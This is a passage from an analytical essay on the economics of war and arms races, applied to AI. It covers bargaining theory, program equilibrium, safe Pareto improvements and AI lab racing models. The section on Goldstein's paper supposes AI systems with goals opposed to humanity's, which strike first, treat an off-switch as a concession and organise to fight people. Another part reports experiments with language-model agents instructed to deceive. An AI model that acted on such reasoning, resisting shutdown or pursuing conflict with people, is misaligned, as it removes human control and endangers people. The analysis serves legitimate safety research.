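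Powell reaches a related conclusion without assuming that arming starts afresh. If two patient states must maintain their forces forever, at least one of them prefers war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they jointly spend on deterring each other. At today's military spending of 2.5 percent of world output, only an almost harmless war would meet this condition. If rivals spent half of their resources on arms, even a war that destroyed 40 percent of those resources would meet it. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter an attack, but wrote that the cost of doing so indefinitely might "drive us to war" or to dictatorship.

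A patient party also loses relatively less from a war whose damage is temporary. Suppose war would stop all income for five years, followed by a full recovery. For a party that discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the war destroys 22 percent of the value of all future income. At 1 percent a year, it destroys only 5 percent. In the example of the rising rival, the shift in power needed to provoke an attack would fall from about 28 percentage points to about 5. Temporary destruction might therefore do little to deter AI systems that planned for millions of years, though permanent damage would still deter them.

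Historical evidence for this motive is suggestive at best. Skaperdas notes that the First World War continued long after both sides could see from the trench fighting that neither would win quickly, and that the Allies in the Second World War fought on until they had crushed Germany and Japan. The hope of lasting dominance, or of preventing a comeback, would explain both cases, but so might hatred or leaders' fear of what would happen to them after a compromise. Skaperdas presents the long view as one of several causes that economists have neglected in favour of private information.

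### What an armed peace costs

Rivals that avoid war still have a reason to arm, because each side's share of a settlement may depend on how well it could fight. In the guns-and-butter model from earlier, with two equal parties and r = 1, if the parties settle and divide the butter in proportion to their guns, each still puts 50 percent of its resources into arming, just as in the basic model. If war would have destroyed a share f of all the butter, settling saves only that share.

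Now suppose they use a different rule. Each party first gets what it could have expected from war, and they split the butter saved by peace equally. With B for the total butter and p for its chance of winning, a party receives

p(1 − f)B + fB/2

Guns affect only the first part directly. The more destructive war would be, the smaller that part is, and the less each party gains from another gun. Working out the best choice as before gives

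share of resources spent on arming = (1 − f)/(2 − f)

If each party starts with 100 units of resources, the two rules give:

| Share war would destroy | Arming, butter divided by strength | Arming, gains from peace split equally | Butter each party gets under the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 44% | 56 |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 67 |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 91 |

Under division by strength, each party gets 50 units of butter no matter how much a war would destroy. So two worlds with the same weapons and no wars could waste very different amounts only because their inhabitants bargain differently.

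Skaperdas shows that this holds more generally. Suppose a rule divides a prize of fixed size by giving weight γ to relative strength and splitting the rest equally. Each side then spends γ/4 of the prize on arms and has (2 − γ)/4 left. At γ = 1 both figures are 25 percent, while at γ = 0 neither side arms and each gets half the prize. Ordinary bargaining theory takes threats as given, so changing the rule only moves value from one party to another. But when the parties choose how heavily to arm, a rule that gives less weight to threats can leave both better off.

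But the rule at γ = 0 is fragile. If neither side has weapons, a side that secretly builds a few could win everything, and it would prefer war to an equal split whenever war destroyed less than half the prize. An equal split of the gains from peace avoids this weakness because it always gives each side more than it expects from fighting. Parties could move closer to γ = 0 if something besides their own weapons deterred cheating, such as inspections or a coalition that would act against a cheater.

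In the table, more destructive weapons can leave the parties better off over a single round. If the chance of war were 10 percent with either kind of weapon, arming and war together would consume 17 percent of the parties' resources when war destroyed 90 percent, and 46 percent when it destroyed 20 percent. But a 10 percent risk repeated ten times gives a 65 percent chance of at least one war, and the nine-tenths destroyed by the worse weapons might never be recovered. Using fewer resources on arming is worth that risk only if the parties can keep the chance of war very low for as long as the weapons exist.

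### War between people and AI systems

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems. Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have almost no need to bargain. Goldstein argues that in the middle range the usual causes of peace might be missing, so war is a substantial risk even if both sides act rationally.

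The first danger is disagreement about who would win. Test scores don't translate into odds of military victory, people can't easily see how an AI system reaches its decisions, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI systems to learn from. The two sides may still agree on the odds if both find the outcome equally hard to predict, but Goldstein replies that they may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people may refuse to believe an AI system could be a serious opponent. People who are certain that humans would win see little reason to offer anything.

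Goldstein's second danger is a rapid shift in power. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help to improve their successors. By Powell's condition, people might want to attack while they could still win, and the AI systems, expecting this, might strike first. Some compromises would themselves shift power. A working off-switch would weaken the AI systems, while permission to improve themselves would strengthen them, so conceding either would change the terms of every later bargain.

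This comparison with rising states has limits. A sudden jump in an AI system's test score doesn't necessarily mean a sudden jump in its chance of winning a war, and Fearon's later model suggests that rivals can settle by bargaining when power shifts gradually. People also supply the chips and electricity that AI systems need to grow, whereas Sparta didn't supply Athens with its navy. People could therefore slow the shift in power without a war, which is why Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities. But a country that slowed down alone might fall behind rival countries.

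The third danger is that a war, once begun, might not stay limited. Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without any formal agreement by stopping at an obvious line, such as a coast or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein models this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can encourage this belief by sparing each other's civilians and cities. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

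AI systems would still have physical assets to lose, since data centres and power stations can't be moved to avoid an attack. Goldstein mentions Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" for acts of war, and suggests that each human city could correspond to a particular computing cluster. Another proposal is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to defend and respect.

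Goldstein describes how AI systems might learn to act together well enough to fight a war, which critics may doubt they could do. The systems might begin with strikes and shared funds and later form police forces, and Goldstein adds that even loosely organised groups can fight civil wars. The paper also suggests building AI systems in many different ways to make it harder for them to combine against people. That could backfire in bargaining, because a divided group has trouble making all its members keep a promise. Other proposals would give AI systems more to lose from war, through trade and property rights, or a place in democratic institutions. The last idea relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other, and nobody knows whether that would hold for voters who aren't human.

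Goldstein's argument applies less strongly to a conflict between two AI powers. Systems with similar designs might analyse evidence in the same way, and each would have data centres that the other could threaten or spare. Their relative strength could still change just as quickly, so the commitment problem would remain even if they agreed on how likely each was to win.

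## What AI systems could disclose and promise

Fearon's two causes of war, hidden information and promises that a party could later break, are hard for people to remove. A general can't let the enemy read his mind, and a government can't bind its successors. An AI system might be able to do both, because it consists of files that a rival could in principle read, copy and test, and it could be rebuilt to keep a bargain. This is the best argument for Gooen's hope that smart AIs would negotiate for their owners instead of fighting. If it holds, the savings could include most of the cost of arming, since no one would need to buy weapons against a rival that had visibly bound itself not to attack.

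### Programs that read each other

Suppose two AI powers each decide, once and at the same moment, whether to arm. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second:

| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A stays unarmed | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each get more by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1. If neither armed, each would get 3.

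*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) modifies the game so that each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. Suppose both submit a program that stays unarmed if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise. The two programs match, so each side gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program arms and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Each program is also a conditional commitment, meaning a binding policy that depends on what the other party has bound itself to do.

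Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, programs can sustain not just this bargain but every outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the raffle for a prize of 100, two equal rivals normally spend 25 each and gain 25 each. With readable programs, they could spend almost nothing and gain 50 each. But a rival that spent the full 100 would leave the other side with no profitable reply, so programs with this threat built in can also support a split of 90 to 10, or the original outcome, where each spends 25. The theorem shows that a good bargain is possible, but not which bargain the parties will reach.

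Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. It will not cooperate with a rival that has the same intentions if their code differs by a single comma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that look for a mathematical proof of how the other will behave, so their code need not match. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability, implies that two FairBots will both find this proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

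Caspar Oesterheld found a simpler method, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs happens to cooperate outright, on average after about 100 levels. The programs at every level above then cooperate too. An opponent that always arms gets 5 once in a hundred times and 1 otherwise, or 1.04 on average, so exploiting the program is hardly worthwhile.

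Most current AI systems are not programs of this kind. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network stores its strategy as millions of numbers with no readable structure, and that very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. The paper proposes that language models write their strategies as ordinary code that other language models can read. But a rival must also believe that this code is what controls the missiles, which DiGiovanni and Clifton list as a practical obstacle. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), revealing source code may be impractical anyway, and separately built systems may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

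### Secrets told in exchange for a promise

In the last section's example, A didn't know whether B was hardy or vulnerable, and A's low offer led to war half the time, with an average loss of 7.5 percent of the prize. Suppose B can prove how hardy it is by letting in inspectors. That ability is often enough to end the secrecy, because those with the most to gain from inspection accept it first, and everyone else then has to do the same or look weak.

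The process breaks down if the inspectors learn too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so the rival won't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who come to measure the army will also find the weak point. Suppose an attack there would reduce B's payoff by 0.1, and A would offer B 0.47 if the inspection proved B hardy, slightly more than the 0.45 B expects from war. After the inspection and the attack, B would have 0.37, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

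Conditional disclosure removes this difficulty. B's program reveals its secrets only to a program that is committed to making a specified offer and not exploiting them. If the offer is always 0.02 more than B would get by fighting, a hardy B gets 0.47 and a vulnerable B gets 0.22. A then keeps 0.53 or 0.78, an average of 0.655, compared with 0.60 from the low offer. A and both types of B gain while avoiding war.

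DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, in general, parties with such programs can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided each gets at least what it could secure against rivals that punished it and told it nothing. They also suggest how AI systems might do this. Each system places a copy of itself in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report back only what their commitments allow, and if one tries to smuggle out anything else, the box deletes its contents. No mediator has to judge the bargain, but both sides have to trust the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal standard and say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough to meet it.

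### A successor that carries out the treaty

Rival AI systems that can't bind themselves to a treaty might instead jointly design a successor that both trust and whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes this as a "value handshake". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) In the last section's example of a rising power, A and B would both have accepted a permanent deal that gave A 0.34 and B 0.66, but A couldn't promise to respect it once A was stronger. A successor that held the disputed resources and ran 34 percent of them for A and 66 percent for B would have no reason to change the shares as A grew stronger.

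Handing control to the successor is the hard part, because the successor must become strong enough that neither parent can take the resources back. Until then, a parent that has already given up its weapons can't defend itself against the other. The parents could transfer control in small steps, as Fearon's later model of gradual concessions suggests, if no single step changes the odds of war much. They also have to agree on what the successor should want, so their dispute over resources becomes a dispute over its design.

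### Why ability may not be enough

Clifton argues that even very capable AI systems might fail to use these tools. One worry is that early systems might be able to start a ruinous war before they can design a trustworthy successor or understand a rival's inner workings. If this gap lasts five years and the chance of war is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one war is almost 10 percent. If a war would destroy half of everything, the expected loss is about 5 percent, however well the survivors cooperate afterwards.

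Competition could lengthen the gap, because a more transparent system takes time and effort to design, and a developer that spends a year on it may fall behind one that doesn't. In the example with the inspectors, the two sides lose 7.5 percent of the prize on average because of hidden information, so they have no reason to give up more than that to remove it. Removing it could take much more for very complex systems. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing a large AI civilisation is to fight may be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations.

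Partial progress in making commitments credible could even make conflict worse. A threat is more tempting if others are sure to believe it, so an AI system that can bind itself more firmly may threaten more often, and some of those threats will fail. Clifton concludes that it isn't clear whether more credible commitments would reduce the total loss from conflict.

### Two demands for 60 percent

Perfect credibility also wouldn't prevent conflicts that start when AI systems commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If each system sees the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done.

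Suppose the resource is worth 100 and each side binds itself to demand either 60 or 40. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally and each gets 50. If both demand 60, they fight, and each ends up with 20 on average.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 20, 20 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B demanding 60. A expects 60 − 40q from demanding 60 and 50 − 10q from demanding 40, so it should demand 60 whenever q is below one-third. If each side thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other will demand 60, both commit to demanding 60 and they fight. The fight destroys 60 percent of the resource, even though neither side lied, broke a promise or misjudged the other's strength.

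To avoid conflict, each side could promise to demand 60 unless the other has already bound itself to an incompatible demand. But a rival that sees this escape clause will bind itself to such a demand first and get what it asks for. As DiGiovanni notes, an AI system that foresees this may prefer to leave the clause out.

Letting the programs read each other does not solve the problem either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time but prefer different slots. A flexible program holds out for its own slot but accepts the other slot if the other program will never change its choice. If each side expects the other to send a flexible program, each does best to send one that never changes its choice, and the meeting doesn't take place.

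### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed looking for "safe" Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni defines informally as changes to how parties bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The parties make the demands they would have made anyway and agree only to make failure less destructive, so they don't have to agree on what would be fair.

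Two countries on the verge of war might, for instance, instruct their negotiators that if talks fail, they should hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI system demands half the say over a successor's values, while the other demands 80 percent and threatens to use a doomsday device if it is refused. Each could add a clause, which applies only if the other has it too, saying that if they fail to agree, both will try to take over without doomsday devices. Their demands would still be incompatible, but the conflict would not destroy the world.

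A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. Suppose B threatens to destroy factories worth 50 to A, which would use up resources worth 10 to B. A gives in nine times out of ten and B carries out the threat the other time, so the average loss is 6. Now A builds a successor that also dislikes something harmless, such as B running a computer simulation of clouds, and that gives in just as often to threats to do this. If the simulation would use up only 9 of B's resources, B will threaten that instead. The average loss falls to 0.9, all of it B's computing resources, but B still extorts as much as before.

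It is less clear that each party would want to join. Suppose the two sides in the demand game agree to toss a coin for the whole resource whenever their demands clash. A clash leaves each of them 50 on average instead of 20, so demanding 60 becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. If both demand 60 and respect the toss, nothing is wasted. But a party that expected its rival to settle for 40 when it demanded 60 would now get 50 on average instead of 60, and would prefer not to agree to the toss. If one side failed to respect the result, the higher demands would lead directly to war.

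DiGiovanni therefore suggests that a party should join only if its rival would make the same demands either way. He calls this condition participation independence. Checking it means working out what the rival would have done if the party had stayed out, which is harder than reading the rival's promises.

Parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the problem they were trying to solve. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. If the original demands clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and the programs choose one that appears in both sets. Under certain assumptions, a party does no worse by including outcomes that give it only as much as the efficient agreement that is worst for it. If both parties do this, neither gets less than that amount.

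In the demand game, the worst efficient agreement for either side gives it 40, so a clash would leave each with at least 40 instead of 20. The guarantee is much weaker if a party may demand everything, because the worst efficient agreement for a side then gives its rival the whole resource and leaves it with zero. In that case, the guarantee protects a party only from wars that would leave it worse off than complete surrender, for example by destroying what it already owned. Those may be the wars that matter most, but the theorem wouldn't rule out an ordinary war that left both sides with something.

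The assumptions are strong too. The parties must choose their programs at the same time, read each other's programs exactly and have no other secrets, and each must be certain that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the event, and find that even deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some cases.

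AI systems could also give up the option before they understand it. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but if a war killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial tests of whether current models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements. The Center, a British charity where DiGiovanni leads this research, says a staff shortage is holding the work back.

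### Bargaining without equilibrium

Most of the results so far assume that the parties have reached an equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the demand game, each side demands 60 one-third of the time, so they clash in one case out of nine and lose an average of 6.7 percent of the resource. But if each side believes the other has a 25 percent chance of demanding 60, both demand 60 every time and lose 60 percent. The equilibrium figure is a good estimate only if each side has come to predict the other's behaviour accurately. People in laboratory experiments usually learn to do this through repetition, but AI powers may settle their most important dispute only once.

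DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops the assumption that the AI systems have reached an equilibrium. In the first of two phases, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, can each bind themselves fully or partly, for instance by vowing never to accept less than half, or by handing later decisions to a successor. Each can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to make commitments, and can open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has done. The second phase begins once each knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then bargain until they agree or lock in incompatible demands.

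Refusing information can be reasonable. In the demand game, if Alice is watching, Bob can first commit to demanding 60, and she will settle for 40. If she refuses to look, his early commitment can't influence her, so he has less reason to make it. But Bob can also refuse to look, and then each has to guess what the other will demand, even though both had the technology to see everything.

The model assumes that there are only two AI systems, that every commitment is fully credible and that neither system has private information. It doesn't assume that they maximise expected value, commit at the same moment or judge each other accurately. DiGiovanni left its implications for later essays, so the model is a framework and gives no estimate of the loss. But it suggests that the loss could depend heavily on what AI systems happen to believe about one another early on, which the usual theory can't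 predict.

### Preferences that favour conflict

Everything above assumes that the parties would rather avoid a fight. Clifton calls preferences that make fighting more attractive "conflict-prone". An unforgiving system would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it hadn't chosen, and a system that likes risk may prefer gambling on war to accepting a guaranteed share. A purely spiteful system wants only to make its rival worse off, so no deal could be better for both. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely but warns that milder versions shrink the range of possible deals.

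The effect of mild spite is easy to calculate. As in the earlier contest with spiteful rivals, let each side count a unit lost by the other as worth s units to itself. War costs A c1 and B c2. Each side now takes some satisfaction in the other's losses, and working out which divisions both still prefer to war gives

width of the bargaining range = (c1 + c2)(1 − s)/(1 + s)

If war would cost each side 0.1, the range of acceptable deals is 0.2 wide without spite, only 0.07 wide at s = 0.5, and gone at s = 1. If the two sides also disagree about the odds, so that their estimated chances of winning add up to 1.1, rivals without spite can still find a deal, but rivals with s = 0.5 can't. Neither inspection nor binding promises would help at s = 1, because the two sides aren't making a mistake by their own standards, even though fighting would still destroy resources.

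AI systems might pick up such preferences in training. If developers keep whichever system scores best against its opponents, a system can improve its chances by giving up one point to make its rival lose two. Clifton compares this with the evolution of spite in animals and recommends finding and removing training environments that reward spite. An AI system might also learn from human examples to be more vindictive than people would endorse on reflection. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models and how to steer them.

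### What experiments have found

Early experiments gave little support to the idea that clever negotiators reach agreement more often. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite work from 2017 in which Lewis and colleagues trained one agent to negotiate by trial and error and another to imitate people. The agent trained by trial and error failed more often to reach agreement with humans. Rivera and colleagues' simulated crises also suggest that an AI system may not take a peaceful way out when it has one.

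*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do what program equilibrium requires. The first test used 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that behave partly at random.

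Whether 88 percent is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that two peaceful powers play the arming game from the start of this section, and each stays unarmed if it reads the other's program as peaceful. If each reads correctly 88 percent of the time, each gets 2.87 on average, close to the 3 it would get if neither made mistakes. But if the payoff for staying unarmed against an armed rival is −100 instead of 0, the average falls to −7.7, and both would rather arm. Newer models probably read code more accurately than o4-mini, but the test programs weren't written to fool an AI reader, as a rival's might be.

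In the second experiment, a Chinese model, Kimi K2, wrote the programs. Each pair of agents met for ten rounds, and before each new round they could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when that was to their advantage. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played a game in which two players collect coins on a grid, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points.

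The deceptive agents wrote more programs that tried to exploit their opponents, but didn't score much higher than them, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other types. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents relied on what had happened in earlier rounds. AI powers making a single decisive bargain would have no earlier rounds to learn from. Hutter had previously found that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, didn't settle on cooperation even when they were transparent to each other.

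Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types multiply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could last, but so could one of deceptive agents. That game has a famous simple solution, to cooperate first and then copy the opponent, which appears many times in models' training data. In the less familiar coin game, agents that cared only about their own score displaced both other types, even though the agents' code was transparent.

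## Racing when one competitor's haste endangers all

Rivals can also destroy value without fighting, by developing a dangerous technology too fast. If a company skips safety tests to release a more capable AI system first, and people then lose control of that system, its competitors suffer too. A risk of disaster that one competitor's haste imposes on all of them is called a shared hazard. The total loss includes this hazard through h, the fraction by which competition reduces the chance of survival that a coordinated world would have.

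The chance that a race ends in disaster is a ceiling on h. If that chance is 30 percent, even perfect coordination could only raise the competitors' chance of survival from 70 to 100 percent, so h is at most 30 percent. Racing can therefore more than halve their chance of survival only if a race is more likely than not to end in disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and widely cited model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful technology, and each gives up some of its capability for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the probability that its technology is safe equals the amount of capability it gave up.

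Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and care only about winning with a safe technology. One has a capability of 1 and the other 0.7. The weaker team can compete at 0.7 only by giving up safety altogether. The leader can therefore keep at most 0.3 of safety without risking defeat, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the teams are equally capable, neither can keep any safety without falling behind, so disaster is certain.

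Armstrong and colleagues found that fierce rivals can be in more danger when they know each other's capabilities. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager trace this result to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their model, luck also plays a part. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut corners, and the first effect is usually larger unless the race is very decisive. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the losers' systems can cause a disaster too, because teams that are behind take more risks and every team is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

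Tullock's formula gives a rough idea of how much decisiveness matters. Suppose N equal rivals each divide their effort between speed and safety. Speed determines who wins, with decisiveness r, and the winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the share of effort it put into safety. Each rival wants the best chance of winning with a safe system. Raising its speed by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by r(N − 1)/N percent. If it already puts a share x of its effort into speed, the same change lowers its safety by x/(1 − x) percent. It does best when the two are equal, which gives

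x = k/(1 + k), where k = r(N − 1)/N

Coordinated rivals could put everything into safety, so x is also h:

| Decisiveness r | h with 2 rivals | h with 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 47% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 71% | 82% |
| 10 | 83% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 95% |

Here k is the dissipation rate from the contest for a fixed prize, but it can rise above 1 because rivals give up safety rather than money. The loss is smaller if losing to a safe rival still has some value. If losing to a safe rival is worth half as much as winning, k is halved, and h for two rivals at r = 10 falls from 83 to 71 percent. The example also assumes that speed always reduces safety. Some safety work makes AI systems more useful, and a team would do that work even in a race.

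### Three labs and one hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) gives a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. (Li Gan is not the Gans of the paperclip model.) The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

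Running a capable system adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds danger at each step. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. A slower race gives researchers more time to learn, but also exposes everyone to dangerous systems for longer.

A disaster at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half of what the labs stand to gain. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

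Now consider a lab deciding whether to take one more month. If all three labs took the month, the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, would fall by some amount. One lab's delay achieves only a third of that. The lab also has to wait longer for its reward, which it discounts at a rate ρ per month, and its odds of winning the prize get worse. Let κ measure how much a head start helps and let π be the prize's share of the total at stake. The lab will accept the delay only if a month taken by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least

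Nρ + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, a ρ of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, a racing lab would gain from a month's delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard by more than 8.25 percentage points. A common rule that binds every lab to the same research share leaves the odds of winning unchanged, so the labs would gain from any extra month that cut the hazard by more than ρ, or 0.25 points. The racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high.

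The results are below, with h worked out from the chances of disaster:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of disaster | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% | 0% |
| Three labs racing, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% | 50% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 73% |
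| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 80% |

Three racing labs survive 25 percent of the time and coordinated ones 94.2 percent, so h is 1 − 0.25/0.942, or 73 percent. This ignores the harm of waiting another 51 months. Discounting for that delay at Gan's rate of 3 percent a year would reduce the loss to 70 percent. But that rate reflects only the labs' interests, and patients waiting for new medicines might consider a delay of more than four years much more harmful.

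The common rule is also a demanding benchmark, since it nearly halts capability research for almost six years. The best rule that delays the end of the race by at most 12 months would still leave a 47 percent chance of disaster. Racing lowers the chance of survival by 53 percent relative to that rule.

### What the 73 percent depends on

None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the benefit of a pause come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Gan assumed the prize's share, a doubling of computing power every six months, and a danger that ends when the race does. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to make this their best choice.

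In a milder version, racing leads to disaster 25 percent of the time. A common rule lowers that to 3.8 percent, and h is only 22 percent.

The assumption that waiting makes AI safer matters even more. Half of the baseline safety learning comes with time alone, without any dedicated computing power. If no safety knowledge accumulated, a slower race would only add months of exposure. Gan found that coordinated labs would then go just as fast as racing ones, so h would be zero however dangerous the technology was.

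Racing labs go faster than coordinated ones because they want the prize and because each ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others. How much it helps to remove the contest depends on whether labs already take that danger into account. If a lottery decided who won the prize and nothing else changed, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of disaster would fall to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would close the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

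The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the baseline and 44 percent in the milder version. These shares partly reflect the assumed speed of the race. Impatience and ignored danger can't explain why labs would use half their computing power for capability research, so in the model the contest has to account for the rest.

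### Open publication and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow labs as much as a common rule. If all three labs published each capability finding immediately, they would advance together, and none could improve its odds of winning by working faster. Extra research by one lab would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as the same increase by all three, and would add a third as much danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, each lab would weigh them as a coordinated group would.

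Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that published its findings after six months would keep a six-month lead, and it might keep its most valuable research secret. Foreign rivals could also use whatever it released. In Gan's model, the disaster is a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with published methods.

Disclosing safety information is different because it doesn't remove a lab's lead. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies may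 develop AI.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could reduce the danger if audits led labs to do more safety research. Suppose every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs would respond by moving all their remaining computing power from customers to capability research, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. The same safety effort under a common rule would leave a 4 percent chance, so h would still be 52 percent.

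Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the lower danger would encourage the labs to go faster, raising the chance to 66 percent. These calculations leave out any direct benefits of the audits, such as stopping the release of a system that failed its tests.

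A voluntary promise to go slowly would achieve little if only one lab kept it. If one lab adopted the research share set by the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster would fall to 57 percent, but this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would bring.

### When each firm can see the other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies why two firms with such preferences might still fail to stop. In the paper's model, each firm improves its technology until it stops for good, and a disaster at any point ends both firms' profits forever. The danger comes from advancing the leading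 firm's technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits slightly but risks losing them all. It should stop once the proportional gain from advancing falls to the hazard rate. If another month of progress would raise profits by 3 percent, the firm should continue if the risk of disaster is 2 percent but stop if it is 4 percent.

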